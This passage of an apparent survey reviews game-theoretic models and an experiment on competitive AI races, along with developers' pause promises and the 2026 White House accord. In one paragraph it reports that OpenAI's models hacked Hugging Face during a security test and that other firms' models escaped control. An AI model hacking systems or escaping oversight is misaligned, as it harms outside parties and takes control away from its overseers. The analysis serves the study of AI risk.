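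*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) objects to two other assumptions: that the slightest lead wins for certain, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In its model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters more, public information can make a race safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard. The danger grows if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, partly because each developer then relies on the other's precautions.

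### Joining a race that nobody should want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The firms trade safety off against speed because they must split scarce resources between the two. As more firms enter, each puts a smaller share into safety, but that share falls steadily rather than dropping suddenly to zero.

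They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda's explanation, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race.

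Suppose a firm would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. If it stays out of the race, its rivals have a 30% chance of causing one, so it expects to lose 30. If it joins, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 35%, but if there isn't one, the firm has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 30. It then expects to lose 35 and gain 6.5, for a total of −28.5. So it joins, although it would rather that nobody built the technology.

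The number of firms also determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra on safety, but past the critical number of firms it makes AGI less safe. A limit on computing power could therefore improve safety in a market with many firms but reduce it in a market with few.

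### Releasing too early

Developers also choose when to release their systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release a possibly unsafe product now or test it and decide later. The first to release gets a larger market share. If a product turns out to be unsafe, its maker can withdraw it but pays for only part of the harm.

Suppose the two firms use the same technology, which has a 60% chance of being safe, and that by next year tests will show for certain whether it is. A firm that releases it now expects to pay 10 points in damages. Next year's market is worth 100 points if the technology is safe and nothing otherwise. If both firms wait, they split the market equally and expect 30 each. If only one releases now, it takes three quarters of the market and expects 45 − 10 = 35, while its rival expects 15. If both release now,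 each expects 20. Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and expect 20 each instead of 30.

If the technology had only a 30% chance of being safe, two firms that waited would expect 15 each. A firm that released alone would expect 22.5 − 10 = 12.5, even if the cost of releasing now were no higher than before, so both firms would wait.

Choi and colleagues find that unreliable tests add a stage in between. A release reveals more about safety than such a test does, and the firms' combined profits may be highest if both release at once. But each firm would rather wait and learn from the other's release, so too few release. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms first release too early, then release too little, and finally wait as they would if they were acting together. This last stage is safe only by the standard of the firms' combined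 profit, which leaves out any harm they don't pay for.

A firm that releases early gives up its whole testing period, so in this respect it gives up safety entirely. But firms in the model have only two release dates to choose from, much like the all-or-nothing choice in the beach clean-up. With more dates available, a firm might cut its testing from twelve months to seven.

Rival firms are more likely to race to release their products when those products share the same flaws. If only its rival's product turned out to be unsafe, a firm would get the whole market even if it had waited. A firm gains most from going first when both products turn out to be safe, which happens more often when they share flaws.

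### Danger that slows a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which more danger also restrains firms. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

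Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, so if both race, each firm's profits grow by about 10% a year. If safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, two firms that keep pace with it grow their profits by about 5% a year. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster doesn't depend on how far ahead of safety research the firms are.

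If that risk is below 5% a year, the firms gain more from faster growth than they lose from the danger, so they race. Between 5% and 10%, both would rather keep pace with safety research, but a firm whose rival races regardless still does better by racing, since it would lose 10 points of growth by slowing down. Racing and keeping pace with safety research are then both equilibria. Above 10%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing can't last when the firms start out level. In general, the two limits are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α and β are the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profits, and *g* is the speed of safety research relative to full speed.

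Firms in this model either keep the risk at zero or race without restraint, because development costs nothing and each step multiplies their profits. The only harm they count is lost profits, so a 4% yearly chance of killing everyone would not slow them down, although the public would probably object.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models until release, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. They assume here that a model can't cause a disaster until it is released. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, restraint survives at a 7% risk if firms can hide their progress for less than about five years. At a 5.5% risk, that limit falls to about one year.

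Trust matters as well as secrecy. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can permanently stop racing but aren't sure whether their rival is the kind that never stops. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

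*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, with a "suicide region" in which developers invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. This contradicts the hope that the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe would restrain them. The disagreement depends partly on whether one firm's restraint changes what its rival does. Stopping may make a firm much safer if its rival would stop too, but it adds little safety if the rival would continue anyway.

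### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how a race shortens the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. If a common rule set the same research effort for every lab, at the level that maximised their joint payoff, it would take them 69 months.

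Gan takes the 18 months, the three companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety, that their computing power doubles every six months, and that half of the industry's final value is a prize for commercial leadership. He then calculates that, for three labs to choose that 50%, being a year ahead must multiply a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5. His results come from changing the rules or the number of labs in this model.

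| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs (assumed) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
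| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage of a month's head start and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. Under a common rule the labs would accept the delay for only 0.25%, because nobody would lose ground to a rival and they would count the danger to all of them.

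Gan fixes safety spending at 5%, so it can't fall to zero. Labs instead give up caution about speed, and four labs give up as much of it as the model allows, putting 95% of their computing power into capability. They do this partly because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. If it did, racing labs might leave more computing power for customers. The common rule's 0.06%, which is close to a halt, might also change.

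Racing makes extra safety spending less effective. When Gan raises safety spending to 25% for every lab, racing labs respond by raising their capability spending to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would lower the chance to 4%.

### An experiment with 338 people

None of these models shows how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and had each play a company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split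 them. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules give a large reward for a tiny lead. In a nine-round race, two people who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that person wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group, and so can expect about 99 points. People in every group often chose Unsafe.

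The data did not support the study's preregistered main predictions. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group was added later.

The clearest pattern, from an exploratory analysis, was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For someone who had chosen Safe in the previous round of a level race, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 80% to 90%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

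Falling behind had a weaker effect than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This increase was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for players' first-round choices, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the effect seemed to disappear or even reverse.

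Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. The setbacks hurt only the person who took the risk, unlike a disaster that hits everybody. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that their results don't prove that the choice in one round caused the choice in the next.

### What developers have promised and done

Several AI companies have promised to pause or stop development if their technology became too dangerous. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a letter in which US Senator Bernie Sanders quoted these promises to the companies. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could build them faster than it could follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that it couldn't reduce. OpenAI said the same year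 that it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Gan's model suggests why such a promise is hard to keep. If one of three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut their capability spending only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A more hopeful result from the University of Chicago is that rivals should slow down too if a firm can make its commitment convincing.

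Anthropic's leaders may still have valued safety when they made the change. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he would prefer to slow down if every rival did, but that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he thought he would support a pause on the same terms. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

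This fits a company that still wants a slower race but won't slow down alone. It fits equally well with a company that has come to care less, since supporting a joint slowdown means giving up little until one happens. A unilateral promise to pause was better evidence of how much Anthropic cared, because keeping it would have meant giving something up whatever its rivals did.

OpenAI offers a clearer case of a trade-off. In August 2026, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had decided its new model, Astra, had reached the critical threshold. The company locked the model down, took some extra precautions and slowed development. But it did not want a long pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to release Astra soon. Earlier, OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it noticed only after its models hacked another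 firm, Hugging Face, during a security test. Anthropic and Meta then checked their own records, according to Sanders, and reported that their models had escaped control in similar ways.

Developers spend heavily on some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage them to prevent many types of accident, because this kind of safety is hard to separate from product quality. It finds that they neglect forward-looking research on catastrophes, and cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. This matches Dafoe's narrower claim that competition erodes the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win.

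On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the accord's four parts: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The heads of other companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign.

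The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. According to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Amodei and Altman had pushed for government guardrails, while Trump called the accord "morally" binding and preferred to let the industry police itself. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

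Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. This follows almost directly from his assumptions, since only limits on speed or a smaller reward for arriving first would slow labs much in his model. Audits might do more if firms behave as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where they can restrain themselves when they can see what their rivals are building. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from them.

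### Guidance for modellers

Researchers who model an AI race should define safety. The word has meant precautions, a share of the budget, a testing period and a slower pace, and a developer can increase one of these while cutting another. Researchers should also specify whom safety protects and whether it helps win customers.

They should write out what each developer gets if it wins safely, if a rival wins safely, if everyone slows down and if there is a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does, as it would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. So does the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes. In the earlier example, a lone defector gets 5 points, and players who both cooperate get 3 each. If the danger of racing alone cut the 5 to 2, each player would do best to slow down whenever the other did,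 and they would need trust more than punishment.

The people who make these decisions may disagree about the payoffs. Researchers could survey staff and investors on how bad they think it would be if a careful rival won, compared with a disaster. Their answers would provide an estimate of Armstrong and colleagues' *e* to replace the guess, though they might not answer honestly.

Seemingly technical choices in a model can affect whether safety falls to zero. The model should let developers choose any amount of safety, from none to the maximum, and give them other uses for their money and a realistic budget, which Richardson's equations lacked. It also helps to run the model with both steady and diminishing returns to safety. If developers drop safety completely only when returns are steady, the result reflects the assumed shape of their values as much as the competition.

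Modellers also need to measure the advantage of being first. Gan infers it from a spending figure he assumed. Modellers could instead look at how much revenue a company gains by releasing a better model first, and how much of that revenue it loses when a rival catches up. Until then, they should report a wide range of results, because halving the advantage in Gan's model cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the chance to 81%.

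Anyone making a claim about the number of rivals needs to specify what stays fixed as firms enter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's main model, each new lab brings its own computing power, but the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down as more join, but the total danger still rises in the cases he calculates.

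Modellers should vary how long a developer can keep a new system secret, and could estimate this from how long companies take to release finished models. They should also account for harm from unreleased systems, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test.

In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the number of firms never changes, so no developer goes bankrupt for being careful. These models can show how developers adapt to competition, but not whether it would drive cautious ones out of business. To study that, a modeller would need to know each company's cash, its running costs and how long its investors would wait for returns, which together determine how many months it could delay before running out of money.

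Modellers should list assumed inputs separately from results, as Gan does, and refit the model with different inputs. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. When he assumes a racing period shorter than about 13 months, he can't make the model reproduce the 50% capability spending he started from.

Experiments need a control group with no rival, which both *Moloch's Bargain* and Fernández Domingos and Han's race lacked. A new version of the race could have some people work alone towards a fixed target while others race for it, with the same average reward for both groups. A setback could cost both players their money, and researchers could register the prediction about falling behind before anyone plays.
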